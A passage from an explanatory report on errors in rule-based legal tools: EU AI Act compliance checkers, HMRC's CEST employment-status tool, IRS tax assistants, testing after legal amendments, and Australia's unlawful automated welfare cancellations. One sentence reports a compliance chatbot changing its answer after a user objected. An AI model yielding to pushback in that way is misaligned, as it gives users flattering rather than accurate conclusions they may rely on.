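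Help text beside the question could prevent both mistakes if people read it. The final statement is the last chance to notice an error. "You qualify for the heating grant" gives Fatima nothing to check, whereas "You qualify because you and your husband together have £9,000 a year" would probably make her question the figure.

### Twelve checkers for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices outright, imposes extensive requirements on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and imposes fewer on most other systems. Many organisations offer online checkers that tell a company which category its system falls into. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* examines 12 of them, chosen from 45 candidates. The researchers found the candidates by searching as a software developer might, on Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for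 custom versions of ChatGPT. They kept tools that were open to the public, carried out an assessment, had a visible following, and relied on the final text of the act. Six of the 12 are branching questionnaires, two are questionnaires with a fixed list of questions, two are chatbots, and two analyse documents or test results. One comes from the European Commission, and another had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

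The researchers wrote fact sheets for six invented systems, each aimed at a different part of the act:

| System | Category it was meant to test |
|---|---|
| Software that recognises employees' emotions at work | prohibited |
| Program that screens job applicants' CVs | high-risk |
| Chatbot in an online shop | transparency duties |
| General-purpose model that other developers can use | general-purpose AI |
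| Email spam filter | minimal risk |
| Model that serves only for research | outside the act |

They turned each fact sheet into answers for the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. They also checked which of 18 selected articles each of the 12 tools dealt with:

| Subject | Article | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 5 | 10 |
| High-risk classification | 6 | 10 |
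| Transparency duties | 50 | 9 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | 51 | 9 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 53, 55 | 7 and 6 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | 4 | 6 |
| Duties of providers | 16 | 6 |
| Duties of deployers | 26 | 5 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | 9–15 | 4 or 5 each |
| Fundamental-rights assessment, registration | 27, 49 | 3 each |

A few yes/no questions can sort systems into categories, so most tools do this. Articles 9 to 15 of the act cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Whether a company meets them depends on its records and procedures, which are much harder to capture in a form. Apart from indirect references, none of the six branching questionnaires covers these seven articles. A firm that sells CV-screening software could therefore correctly learn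 that its product is high-risk without learning what the act requires the firm to do.

All eight questionnaires gave a risk level and listed duties, but only four established whether the user was the system's provider or its deployer, who have different duties. Average report length ranged from 46 to 1,023 words across the tools. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". The researchers accept that some hedging is right, because a tool may lack a relevant fact. They recommend that a report give the current conclusion, name the missing fact, and explain how the answer would change once the user supplies it.

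The study gives no error rate because the researchers did not fix a legally correct answer for every output. The right answer often depends on details and exceptions outside the fact sheets. Two of the researchers marked the tools and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not measure how often they had initially agreed. The researchers also entered all the answers for the 48 reports themselves, so the reports show what the tools do with informed input. Ordinary users would probably do worse.

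Some of the tools are meant only to classify risk, so omitting Articles 9 to 15 is not a flaw in them. But users may not see the difference between classifying risk and checking compliance. Four of the 12 tools have "Compliance Checker" in their names, and three of those cover none of the seven articles.

### One question about biometric identification

Real-time biometric identification means recognising people as they pass, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a list. Article 5 bans only a narrow form of it, and even that form has exceptions. The question in the checker from the company Trail ML closely matched the banned form: "real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement". In the TÜV Risk Navigator, the corresponding option read "real-time biometric identification", and selecting it immediately gave the result "prohibited".

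A football stadium might compare the faces of arriving fans with a list of people it has banned. The system works in real time, at a distance and in a public place, but the Article 5 ban does not apply because the stadium is not enforcing the law on behalf of the police. The act still treats the system as high-risk, and data protection law also restricts it. The stadium can truthfully answer no to Trail ML's question. In the TÜV tool, the truthful answer leads to the wrong category, and the user can continue only by falsely selecting "none of the practices mentioned".

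Leaving the exceptions aside, the ban has four conditions: the identification must be real-time, remote, in a public place and for law enforcement. Eight of the 16 combinations of these conditions involve real-time identification, and the ban covers only one of the eight. A tool with the shortened option tests only for real time, so it wrongly classes the other seven as prohibited. A company that believed the result might abandon a system that the act allows. The tool's rule could still be correct, for example "the system is prohibited if the user reports an Article 5 practice". The error comes from the option's wording, which omits conditions that the rule relies on.

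The TÜV tool also had the lowest share of hedged sentences among the eight questionnaires, 34 per cent, so definite wording does not show that a tool is accurate.

A developer whose product only unlocks a phone by face could select "biometric identification" and receive a conclusion about a different kind of system. A follow-up question about who uses the system, and for what, would catch this mistake. In the 12 tools, the researchers saw no explicit check that a user's answers were complete, consistent or legally sensible before the tool gave a conclusion.

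The chatbots' answers were also inconsistent. One chatbot classed a system as prohibited when using the language model GPT-4o, but correctly classed it as high-risk when using GPT-5. In another conversation, the same chatbot changed its answer after the user objected.

### The UK's employment status tool

Official tools have a larger audience and more legal support, but they depend on users' answers in the same way. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, launched Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) in March 2017. It concerns the IR35 rules, which apply to people who do an employee's job but bill for it through their own company and so pay less tax. Since April 2017, public bodies that hire such workers have had to decide whether to tax them as employees, and medium and large private firms have had to do so since April 2021.

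The law has no single definition of employment. Courts weigh several factors, including whether the worker may send a substitute, who controls the work, and who bears the financial risk. CEST turns these factors into multiple-choice questions and gives one of three results: employed, self-employed, or unable to determine.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the implementation of IR35 tax reforms* (2022) describes a problem with a question about substitutes. Hiring managers using the original tool had to say whether they would "ever reject" a substitute with the same skills and security clearance. A manager who had never turned one down could honestly answer that the organisation would always accept. If the manager also answered that the worker had to pay the substitute, the result was "self-employed". But HMRC wanted to know whether the contract allowed the organisation to refuse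 a substitute. If it did, the manager should have chosen the other answer, whatever happened in practice.

By September 2021, HMRC had found this mistake in every compliance review that had completed its advanced fieldwork. In some organisations, it had led managers to class most contractors as self-employed when they should have been taxed as employees. Government departments and agencies recorded £263 million in their 2020–21 accounts for tax they had paid, owed or expected to owe because they had applied the rules wrongly. The substitute question accounts for only part of that sum, since a third of the reviews also found that managers had overestimated the contractors' financial risk.

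Users' opinions of CEST did little to reveal its problems. In HMRC's 2018 survey, 91 per cent of public bodies that ran their own payroll found the tool helpful, as did 78 per cent of those that ran payroll for several organisations. Someone who misreads a question and gets a clear answer has no reason to complain.

### Watching people answer

HMRC rewrote the tool in 2019 and watched people use prototypes. Its *Digital User Research Reports* describe five people, all confident about tax, who tried one on 2 April. Several misunderstood a question about whether the worker would be an "office holder", a legal term that includes company directors. One contractor asked, "An office holder is just an admin role, right?" All five reached a result, but the researchers noted that they might have done so without fully understanding the questions. A high completion rate would therefore not have revealed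 the problem.

Two weeks later, five hiring managers tried a reworded question, and all of them understood it. In the same session, a question about invoices puzzled several managers, and one responded to a question about paid helpers with "Santa's little helper?" In the next round, a question about company benefits led one manager to think of the gym and the canteen. In all, 64 people took part, according to HMRC's *Enhancement to CEST IT Test plan approach*. Each round had only a few participants, and the groups differed, so the results cannot show how often the public misreads a question. They are still good evidence that a particular wording can fail, because one person's misunderstanding is enough to show that.

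Help text was less useful than HMRC had hoped. The researchers found that people skipped the "Before you start" part of the new opening screen. The National Audit Office also reported that the technical guidance was long and separate from the tool, so managers struggled to find the passage for the question they were answering. Few people seem to have looked for the guidance. Between November 2019 and August 2021, people completed CEST about 1.84 million times and followed the link from its opening page to the guidance about 216,000 times, roughly 12 visits for every 100 results. Some users may have reached the guidance another way.

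### Testing against judges and against HMRC

HMRC kept few records of its original tests of CEST. The Register (2019) reports that HMRC described the rules as "developed in a workshop" and named the rules as the only documented output. HMRC also maintained that it had tested them with its lawyers against live and settled cases. It later published results for 24 cases, and Tax Journal's *HMRC publishes CEST tool test results* (2018) reports that CEST's result differed from the appeal outcome in two of them.

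The tests of the 2019 version are more informative, because HMRC separated the rules from the facts. HMRC's *Enhancement to the Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) Technical Testing* lists five completed cases that HMRC had lost in a tribunal. Officials ran each case through CEST twice, once on the facts as the judge had found them and once on the facts as HMRC had seen them when it submitted the case. In all five cases, CEST gave the tribunal's result, that IR35 did not apply, on the judge's facts and the opposite result on HMRC's.

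This is some evidence that the rules were sound. It also shows how much the answers depend on the facts entered. In these cases the tax authority's own specialists had supplied facts that a judge did not accept, and a hiring manager filling in a form is unlikely to do better.

The agreement with the judges is less impressive than it looks, because the testers worked from published decisions, which include the outcome. Where a judge had made no finding on a point, they chose an approximation from the two sides' arguments. ContractorCalculator's *HMRC continues to hide CEST test data* objects that HMRC did not publish the answers it had entered. ContractorCalculator's chief executive, Dave Chaplin, also runs a firm that sells IR35 compliance services and so competes with CEST, but the objection is fair, since nobody outside HMRC can repeat a test without knowing which answers were entered.

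Officials also ran 86 of HMRC's own compliance cases through CEST, which classed 54 as employed and 20 as self-employed and could not determine the other 12. They compared these results with HMRC's view, so agreement shows that the tool matches HMRC's reading of the law, which a court might not share. Two cases changed from self-employed to employed when the testers replaced the taxpayer's interpretation of a group of questions with HMRC's. The questions were about financial risk in one case and control in the other. HMRC responded that its guidance explains how to answer them. But a question that two careful readers can answer differently on the same facts is a fault in the tool, even if the guidance supports one of the answers.

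### One result in five undetermined

In the 21 months to August 2021, CEST gave no determination in about 20 per cent of completed uses, according to HMRC's *Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) usage data*. For workers with their own companies, 50 per cent of the results were outside IR35, 30 per cent inside and 21 per cent undetermined. The undetermined share was about 15 per cent before the 2019 rewrite, although HMRC recorded only around 60 per cent of uses in that period.

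Computer Weekly's *IR35* (June 2025) shows that the share has hardly moved since, using figures that Chaplin obtained from HMRC. In 2023–24, it was 19 per cent for workers with their own companies. The number of results for this group had fallen by 73 per cent in two years, from about 512,000 to 139,000. Chaplin attributed the fall to a loss of confidence. HMRC said it had expected use to decline as employers got used to the rules, and that most users were satisfied. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and satisfaction among the remaining users doesn't explain why others left.

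An undetermined result is not a silent error, because the user knows that the tool did not reach a decision. Critics' stronger complaint is that CEST relied on assumptions where it should have included questions. An employment relationship requires each side to have obligations to the other. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Spot the Difference* explains that the tool used to treat this condition as met in most cases. Since an update in April 2025, CEST has included a question about whether either side must offer or accept further work.

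A long dispute about football referees has prolonged the criticism. Young (2026) reports in *HMRC concedes defeat on referees as decade-long IR35 fight ends* that a tribunal found the referees to be self-employed and that HMRC will not appeal. Chaplin says that CEST returns an undetermined result on the facts of the case, whereas the judge thought the case was not finely balanced. HMRC replied that the decision depended on its specific facts and that the litigation had confirmed its longstanding approach. Chaplin is an interested party, and his result depends on how he answered the questions. If he answered them fairly, CEST can return an undetermined result even when a judge finds the case clear.

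CEST remains in use. HMRC has published the tool's logic, which gives the result for each set of answers, in *Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST)* (2020), a collection of documents it updated in April 2025. Outsiders can now check the rules directly, but they cannot tell from the logic how users understand the questions.

### The Interactive Tax Assistant in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers an online Interactive Tax Assistant, a set of questionnaires on topics such as who must file a tax return and who counts as a dependant. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS, but the audits described here do not give an accuracy rate for this tool alone.

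Accounting Today's *Report Says IRS Needs to Give Better Tax Prep Help* describes an older audit in which TIGTA's staff sought answers to 53 tax questions from the IRS's walk-in centres, phone lines and website, and got 50 correct answers. Even if the questions had been a random sample, three errors in 53 would be compatible with a true error rate between about 1 and 16 per cent. The combined figure does not show how many of the answers came from the website.

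A later audit concerned a tool with a similar name, the Interactive Tax Law Assistant, which IRS employees must use when they answer tax-law questions at the walk-in centres. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* reports that TIGTA's inspectors made 91 unannounced visits and received 19 incomplete or inaccurate answers. (It gives this as 33 per cent of the visits, but 19 is only 21 per cent of 91, so the inspectors probably asked tax questions on fewer than 60 of them.) In all 19 cases, employees such as front-desk greeters had not gone through the required prompts thoroughly. The errors came from facts that nobody collected, as with George in the care home, and do not show whether the tool's rules are right.

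TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) examines the IRS's chatbots, which are separate from the public questionnaires. Measuring the questionnaires' accuracy would require a study that starts from taxpayers' circumstances, has ordinary people answer the questions, and compares the results with experts' answers.

### Simplifying on purpose

HMRC says it leaves a fifth of results undetermined because deciding more cases would require more complex questions, which would burden most users, whose cases are simpler. The checkers that classify risk under the EU AI Act similarly stop before Articles 9 to 15. A form that covered every condition in a statute might be so long that people gave up or answered carelessly.

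The safety of a simplification depends on what happens to the people it leaves out. Suppose the agency finds the heating grant's care-home questions too complicated and considers two shorter versions. One keeps the 28-day question but drops the question about keeping a home, so it refuses everyone who has been in care for longer. The other also keeps only the 28-day question, but refers people to an adviser if they have been in care for longer and would otherwise qualify. Across the 32 combinations of facts, the results are:

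| Version | Right | Wrong | Referred to an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses after 28 days | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| Refers after 28 days | 26 | 0 | 6 |

The version that refuses needs fewer advisers and gives more right answers, so a manager who counted only right answers would choose it. But it tells Ruth that she does not qualify, even though she still rents her flat. With the other version, six kinds of claimant have to make a phone call. HMRC took on similar work when it answered around 40,000 calls about the off-payroll rules between April 2017 and October 2019.

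Referrals also have a weakness, because users can repeat an anonymous questionnaire with different answers until they get the result they want. HMRC's testers noticed that the questions about control made this easy, and the checkers for the EU AI Act have the same problem.

### What disclaimers protect

HMRC states in *Check employment status for tax* that it will "stand by" a CEST result as long as the user's information remains accurate and follows its guidance. This gives users who meet those conditions more protection than most tools offer. The commitment does not cover someone who misunderstood a question, because HMRC then treats the information as inaccurate. The managers who had "always accepted" substitutes were in this position. HMRC found that none of the public bodies it judged to have broken the rules had taken reasonable care, including when they answered the questions in CEST.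 It did not publish a full explanation of what counts as reasonable care until 2020, almost three years after the rules took effect.

Believing that one has been careful is no defence. Ingham (2026), in *Cabinet Office sets aside £38.5m for IR35 bill after HMRC ruling*, describes a department whose accounts stated for five years that it had applied the rules with care. HMRC concluded in October 2025 that it had not, which exposes the department to a penalty of up to £8.9 million on top of the tax. (Ingham does not link the errors to CEST.)

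CEST's opening screen also has a warning about false answers, which users must accept before they continue. The warning may deter people who would manipulate the result, but it cannot help those who answer in good faith.

Six of the eight questionnaires for the EU AI Act carried a disclaimer, either in the report or elsewhere on the website. Such notices warn that the result is only informational or recommend professional advice. They may limit the provider's liability, but they do not help users tell a right result from a wrong one. Stating the facts the answer is based on is more useful, because users can compare them with their own situation. HMRC's 2019 prototype showed users their answers to check before it gave the result, and the people who tried it liked being able to correct them.

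Such a summary has to use the legal meaning of each fact. If the heating-grant tool showed Fatima "Your income: £9,000", she would confirm it because it is true. A better version would ask for the names of the adults in her home, then ask for each one's income and add them up. She would enter £9,000 for herself and £18,000 for her husband, and the tool would refuse the grant under R4 without her needing to know what "household income" means.

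## Changes in the law after the rules were checked

A rule base can pass every check before release and later become wrong because the law it represents has changed. Bench-Capon and Coenen regarded this as the greatest barrier to the routine use of legal expert systems. They compared these systems with programs that diagnose faults in a machine. As long as the machine stays in use, maintainers of a diagnosis program mostly add rules without changing existing ones, whereas an amendment can make a legal rule useless overnight. Payroll programs also depend on the law, but they mainly store rates and thresholds, which change at regular intervals and with plenty of notice. A legal advice system also contains interpretations, which can change at any time.

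Most changes come from sources other than new legislation. British Coal expected roughly 100 alterations a year, of which up to 20 would be new regulations. The others would be up to 25 court judgments, 10 technical instructions, up to 15 of the company's own policy decisions, and about 30 miscellaneous changes, such as new medical opinion on which substances cause dermatitis.

### Amendments, rulings and guidance

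The simplest amendment changes an amount. When the heating grant's income limit rises from £20,000 to £22,000, a system that still uses the old limit wrongly refuses Emil, whose household has £21,000 a year.

Many amendments also have transitional provisions, which set out how the change applies to people affected by the move from the old law to the new. Suppose the legislature raises the qualifying age from 65 to 67 but lets anyone who received the grant on 31 March keep it. If the engineer only changes 65 to 67 in R1, the system will refuse a 66-year-old who is still entitled to the grant. The correct rule depends on whether the person received the grant on 31 March, which the program has never asked, so the engineer has to add that question.

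A court ruling can change the right answer while the text stays the same. The project lawyer decided that everyone who shares a home belongs to the household. If a court later rules that an adult son in the spare room does not count, the system's rule is wrong, even though the wording of clause 1(b) has not changed and the traceability table still looks complete. In common-law countries, courts usually treat such a ruling as what the clause has always meant, so some of the system's earlier refusals were probably wrong too.

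New guidance is even easier to miss. The agency might tell its caseworkers to leave compensation payments out of a household's income. If nobody tells the team that maintains the public tool, the same claimant can get one answer online and another at the office.

### Why old tests keep passing

Regression testing means rerunning all earlier test cases after a change to the program to check whether the change has broken anything. It protects against careless edits but does not show when a program has fallen behind the law, because the reference answers are based on the same outdated law as the rules.

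Suppose the testers of the heating grant use four household incomes (£14,000, £20,000, £20,001 and £45,000) with each of the 16 combinations of the other conditions, which makes 64 cases. When the limit rises to £22,000, the right answer changes from "refuse" to "qualify" in nine of the 16 cases with an income of £20,001. The results then depend on whether anyone has updated the rule and the reference answers:

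| | Rule still at £20,000 | Rule changed to £22,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old reference answers | 64 pass | 9 fail |
| Updated reference answers | 9 fail | 64 pass |

If nobody updates the rule or the tests, every test passes. If the engineer corrects the rule but not the tests, nine cases fail, and a hurried colleague may restore the old limit to make them pass. A smaller test set with only £14,000 and £45,000 would pass in all four situations, so it could not show whether anyone had dealt with the amendment.

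It is safer to update the reference answers from the new text first, then run the tests on the unchanged system. The cases the amendment affects should fail, and no others. If none fail, the tests do not cover the amendment. The engineer then changes the rule and runs the tests again. The test set also needs new borderline cases at £22,000 and £22,001.

### Rules with dates

Replacing £20,000 with £22,000 in R4 creates a new error for anyone whose case belongs to the earlier period. If Emil appeals after the change against a refusal from the year before, the system will tell him that he qualified then, which he did not. A dated rule base keeps both amounts and records when each applies:

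```
the income limit on date d is £20,000 a year
  if d is before 1 April 2027

the income limit on date d is £22,000 a year
  if d is on or after 1 April 2027

R4  x qualifies for the grant on date d
      if x belongs to the eligible group on date d
      and the income of x's household is at most
          the income limit on date d
      and not [clause 2 excludes x on date d]
```

Someone still has to decide whether the date `d` is the day of the claim, the day of the decision or the day the grant is due. A claim made in March and decided in April may have a different outcome depending on the choice. The amending legislation often settles this, so the engineer has to encode its commencement and transitional provisions as well as the new amount.

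Dates also help retire old rules. The South Korean provision that let companies keep their status until 31 March 2018 needs that date as its end date. An agency can also give an end date to any amount that the legislature reviews every year, so that the old figure cannot stay in use by accident. But if refusal is the default, R4 fails for everyone when a limit expires without a replacement. The program should therefore check for a current limit first and, if there is none, display a message that its rules are out of date.

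### Listing what an amendment affects

A maintainer who has linked each rule to its provision can start from the amended clause and list everything that depends on it. For the new income limit, the list goes beyond R4:

| Item that depends on clause 1(b) | What has to change |
|---|---|
| R4 | the income limit |
| N1, the written ground for refusal | the income limit |
| Test cases | nine reference answers, plus new borderline cases |
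| Screens, help text and letters | any mention of £20,000 |
| Caseworkers' guidance | the limit and the date it takes effect |

If the engineer updates R4 but forgets N1, the rules contradict each other for household incomes above £20,000 and up to £22,000, and an automatic check can report the contradiction. Bench-Capon and Coenen recommend such checks whenever somebody adds a rule. Besides the usual anomalies, they look for what they call a soft inconsistency. For example, one rule may put everyone aged 66 in the eligible group while a newer rule keeps everyone aged 66 out of it. Logically, these rules conflict only if somebody is 66, so a checker has to know that there are people of that age before it can report a fault.

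These methods suit small, regular changes. Bench-Capon and Coenen accepted that tools can do little if the legislature rewrites the whole law. But even a one-word amendment can have large effects if nobody lists what depends on it.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Many people in Australia who receive income support while looking for work must complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Since July 2018, the government has enforced these "mutual obligations" through the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. Contracted employment services providers deal with most job seekers and record the obligations they miss.

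A job seeker who misses an obligation without a valid reason receives a demerit. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person, and after five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is able to meet the requirements. Anyone found able to meet them enters the Penalty Zone. In the zone, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, and the person loses four weeks' money and has to apply again. A person leaves the zone after three months without a failure. A large and mostly automated IT system runs this process for more than 640,000 people a month.

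The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a change to section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The section used to say that the Secretary of the department "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. An amending act that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". Officials then had to decide whether the penalty was appropriate in the person's circumstances, as well as whether the person had a reasonable excuse. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

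The system did not change. A Services Australia officer still considered only whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the job seeker had none, the officer recorded the failure and the system cancelled the payment automatically. This continued until 4 July 2024, when the Secretary paused cancellations under the section. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the cancellations had been unlawful.

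The cancellations affected 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second report on the framework, counts 985 cancellations because some people lost their payment more than once. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with 16 per cent of the people using the providers' services. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

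### Why the checks missed it

DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to bring the law closer to existing practice, so it planned no changes to its procedures. The explanatory memorandum reflected the same intention. But Parliament had enacted a broad discretion. Officials were confident about the purpose, so nobody compared the new wording with what the system did.

DEWR's policy team knew that the system cancelled payments automatically, and assumed that the legal team knew too. The legal team assumed that the policy team understood what the new words meant, and did not consider how they would legally affect automated decisions. Services Australia came close to finding the problem in April 2021, before the bill reached Parliament, when it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR repeated that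 the bill would not change any processes, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the question.

Once the amendment was in force, several kinds of quality assurance had a chance to catch the error:

- *Tests before each software release.* These compared the code with the department's business rules, and the business rules still called for cancellation. Such tests also start when the software changes, and here only the law had changed.
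- *DEWR's reviews of cases.* They covered demerits, capability assessments and entry to the Penalty Zone, which all come before the cancellation.
- *Services Australia's checks on decisions.* Checkers had to consider whether the legislation supported a decision, but the agency already believed that the automatic step was lawful.
- *A team for serious harm to customers.* It looked for signs of poor administration, and a cancellation that followed the usual procedure showed none.

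All of these checks relied on a description of the law from before April 2022, just as the old heating-grant tests rely on the £20,000 limit. A traceability table alone would not have helped either, because it would have shown the cancellation rule beside section 42AF(2) both before and after the amendment. Somebody would still have had to reread the section.

Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that DEWR's position in September 2023 was uncertain, but thought the department knew enough by March to act without delay.

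### Why no new value could repair the rule

To bring the heating grant up to date, an engineer replaces one number with another. Section 42AF(2) had no equivalent value. In simplified form, the old law and the new one look like this:

```
Until April 2022

  cancel x's payment
    if x has persistently failed to meet obligations
    and not [x has a reasonable excuse]

From April 2022

  refer x's case to an official
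    if x has persistently failed to meet obligations
    and not [x has a reasonable excuse]

  cancel x's payment
    if an official has considered x's circumstances
    and the official has decided to cancel the payment
```

The new version of the law depends on a decision that nobody was making. For officers to make it, the agencies would have needed another step on the officer's screen, a place to record reasons, guidance on what to consider, and training. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), from a review that DEWR commissioned, found no evidence that the system had ever allowed for such a decision.

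Engineers could not have replaced the officials' discretion with a fixed set of conditions. The act does not list what officials should consider, and the explanatory memorandum covers not only a person who attends later the same day but any case in which the penalty is "not the appropriate response". Australian law lets the Secretary use computer programs to make social security decisions, but the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore advises agencies not to automate a discretion without independent legal advice.

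The missing step would also have been hard to detect from outcomes. DEWR later reviewed all the cancellations and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964, about two-thirds, totalling roughly A$936,000. In many of the remaining cases, an official might have lawfully cancelled the payment. A tester who compared those results with a lawyer's answers would have found that they matched, even though nobody had made the decision that the law required.

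### Faults in the translation of policy

DEWR also found faults that did not involve the 2022 amendment:

| Fault | Found | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Two defects that kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long | July 2023 | 1,165 |
| A repair that left people in the zone after the removal of a demerit | February 2024 | 73 |
| Entry to the zone before the capability assessment was finished | May 2024 | 88 |

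Sources disagree about when the two defects in the top row began and when they were found. According to Deloitte, both operated undetected from July 2018 until 2023. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's timeline, DEWR's IT staff identified one in April 2020 and the other in June 2021, and the second resulted from policy changes made in December 2020. On this account, the department discovered in July 2023 that people had received wrong penalties, two or three years after its IT staff had identified the faults. The repairs came only in August and September 2023.

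Those repairs caused the fault in the second row, which led to 99 wrong penalties. Deloitte blamed lapses in following the department's procedures for regression testing, which is meant to catch such faults. It also blamed the state of the code. Since 2018, programmers had often written changes directly into the code instead of using the system's rule engine. This left thousands of lines that were duplicated, contradictory or needlessly complicated, so a change in one place could easily affect others.

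Deloitte traced the other two incidents to the original design. In 2018 the developers translated the policy into the system's logic incorrectly. The code then worked as designed, so a test comparing it with its specification would have passed. Deloitte therefore considered "IT defect" an imprecise name for these incidents. The finding made Deloitte more confident that the software was stable but less confident in its rules.

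Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) explains why such errors were hard to find. DEWR supplied a list of more than 370 business rules but had not consistently linked them to legislation or policy. The list also mixed rules about people's obligations with rules that only kept the software running. To find out how the system had decided a particular case, staff had to work backwards from the code and the records.

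In September 2024, DEWR found another fault, in the rule that gives people four weeks to reconnect with their provider. The system counted the 28 days from the notice of the missed obligation instead of the notice to reconnect, which gave people two days too few. Test cases in which someone reconnected after one week or six weeks would not have revealed the fault.

Deloitte estimated the rate of detected errors at below 0.01 per cent and compared it with human error rates of 5 to 6.5 per cent in manual data processing. This comparison is too favourable to the system. Deloitte does not show its calculation, but dividing 1,326 people by 640,000 cases a month over five years gives about 0.003 per cent. Most of those cases were never close to a penalty, and the count includes only errors that somebody had found. It also leaves out the 964 unlawful cancellations. For cancellations under section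 42AF(2) between April 2022 and July 2024, the error rate was 100 per cent.

Deloitte reissued both of its documents on 26 September 2025 because some citations and references were wrong and the Final Report had misdescribed a court case. DEWR noted in a letter that the case number Deloitte gave belonged to an unrelated migration case. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. According to Deloitte, the September corrections did not affect its findings. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the page that carries the Final Report, lists a further corrected version dated 3 February 2026.

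### Pausing and restarting the system

On 24 September 2024, DEWR paused cancellations of payments to people who had not reconnected in time, but the system then cancelled 45 more payments. DEWR attributed this to errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. Deloitte recommended a block to stop the system from sending paused cancellations to Services Australia.

Letters and guidance also lagged behind the law. In February 2025, seven months after the pause under section 42AF(2), Services Australia was still warning people that their payment might be cancelled after the next failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that DEWR did not mention the pauses in its guidelines for providers until June 2025. The Ombudsman also judged the approach to compensation unfair, because people had to find records from up to three years earlier to claim for the agencies' own error. DEWR's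 *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations addressed to the department.

The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government set aside A$44 million for the repair, largely for human decision-makers who will consider each person's circumstances. In mid-2026 the department took the IT system down for several months of work, as Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*. In August the department's Secretary, Simon Duggan, set out a staged return in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. He kept section 42AF(2) paused until safeguards are in place, including human involvement where the law requires discretion, and expected it to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

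According to DEWR, two other parts restarted on 26 October 2026: the cancellation of payments to people who do not reconnect within four weeks, and the suspension of payments to people who refuse work. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other groups objected that the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions. The groups say that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the reconnection rules in a single year before the pause. One of them, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted concerns about these cancellations in its second report, but its investigation concentrated on section 42AF(2), so the 310,000 figure remains the group's own estimate.

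The 2022 act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards for the use of technology in employment services. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and is still considering the responses.

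## How unnoticed errors come to light after release

When Deloitte estimated the error rate of Australia's job-seeker penalty system, it could count only the errors that somebody had already noticed. People notice errors in a working system in five main ways, and each needs something that the agency may not have provided. The last column gives a heating-grant error that would probably escape:

| Way of finding an error | What it needs | Error it would probably miss |
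|---|---|---|
| Complaint | a user who suspects that the answer is wrong | Carl's award, because he is happy with it |
| Appeal | a formal decision, and a reviewer who starts from the statute | Ruth's refusal, if it came from an anonymous advice tool |
| Audit of sampled cases | saved facts and answers, and an independent right answer for each | Ruth's refusal, because few claimants share her situation |
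| Comparison with a second calculator | a separate encoding of the same law, run on the same facts | Ada's refusal, if both programs test for "less than £20,000" |
| Monitoring of outcome rates | an expected rate for each group of claimants | Fatima's award, if the question has been misworded since launch |

Outcome rates are easy to monitor, but overall rates can hide errors that affect small groups. If one claimant in 10,000 is in Ruth's position, dropping the exception raises the overall refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points. The refusal rate within her group would be conspicuous at 100%. But a system without the "unless" clause doesn't need information on whether a care-home resident keeps a home, so the agency's records don't show who belongs to that group. An auditor who pulled Ruth's file wouldn't find this information either and would need to phone her.

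### The refusal that leaves no record

Suppose an agency uses the faulty rules to decide claims. Ruth receives a letter refusing the grant, and if she appeals, the agency has a record of her objection even if she loses. If the same rules run in an online advice tool instead, Ruth reads that she does not qualify and never applies, so the agency has no claim to review or refusal to count.

*Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (Escher and Banovic, 2020) describes why errors go unnoticed in American screening tools, short online forms that predict whether a household qualifies for benefits. The prediction is not an official decision, so it leaves no paper trail, and tools offered as confidential erase what the user entered. Each household also sees only its own result, so a pattern of errors is hard to spot.

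Whether anyone hears about an error depends on the type of system and the direction of the mistake:

| | Wrongly told "no" | Wrongly told "yes" |
|---|---|---|
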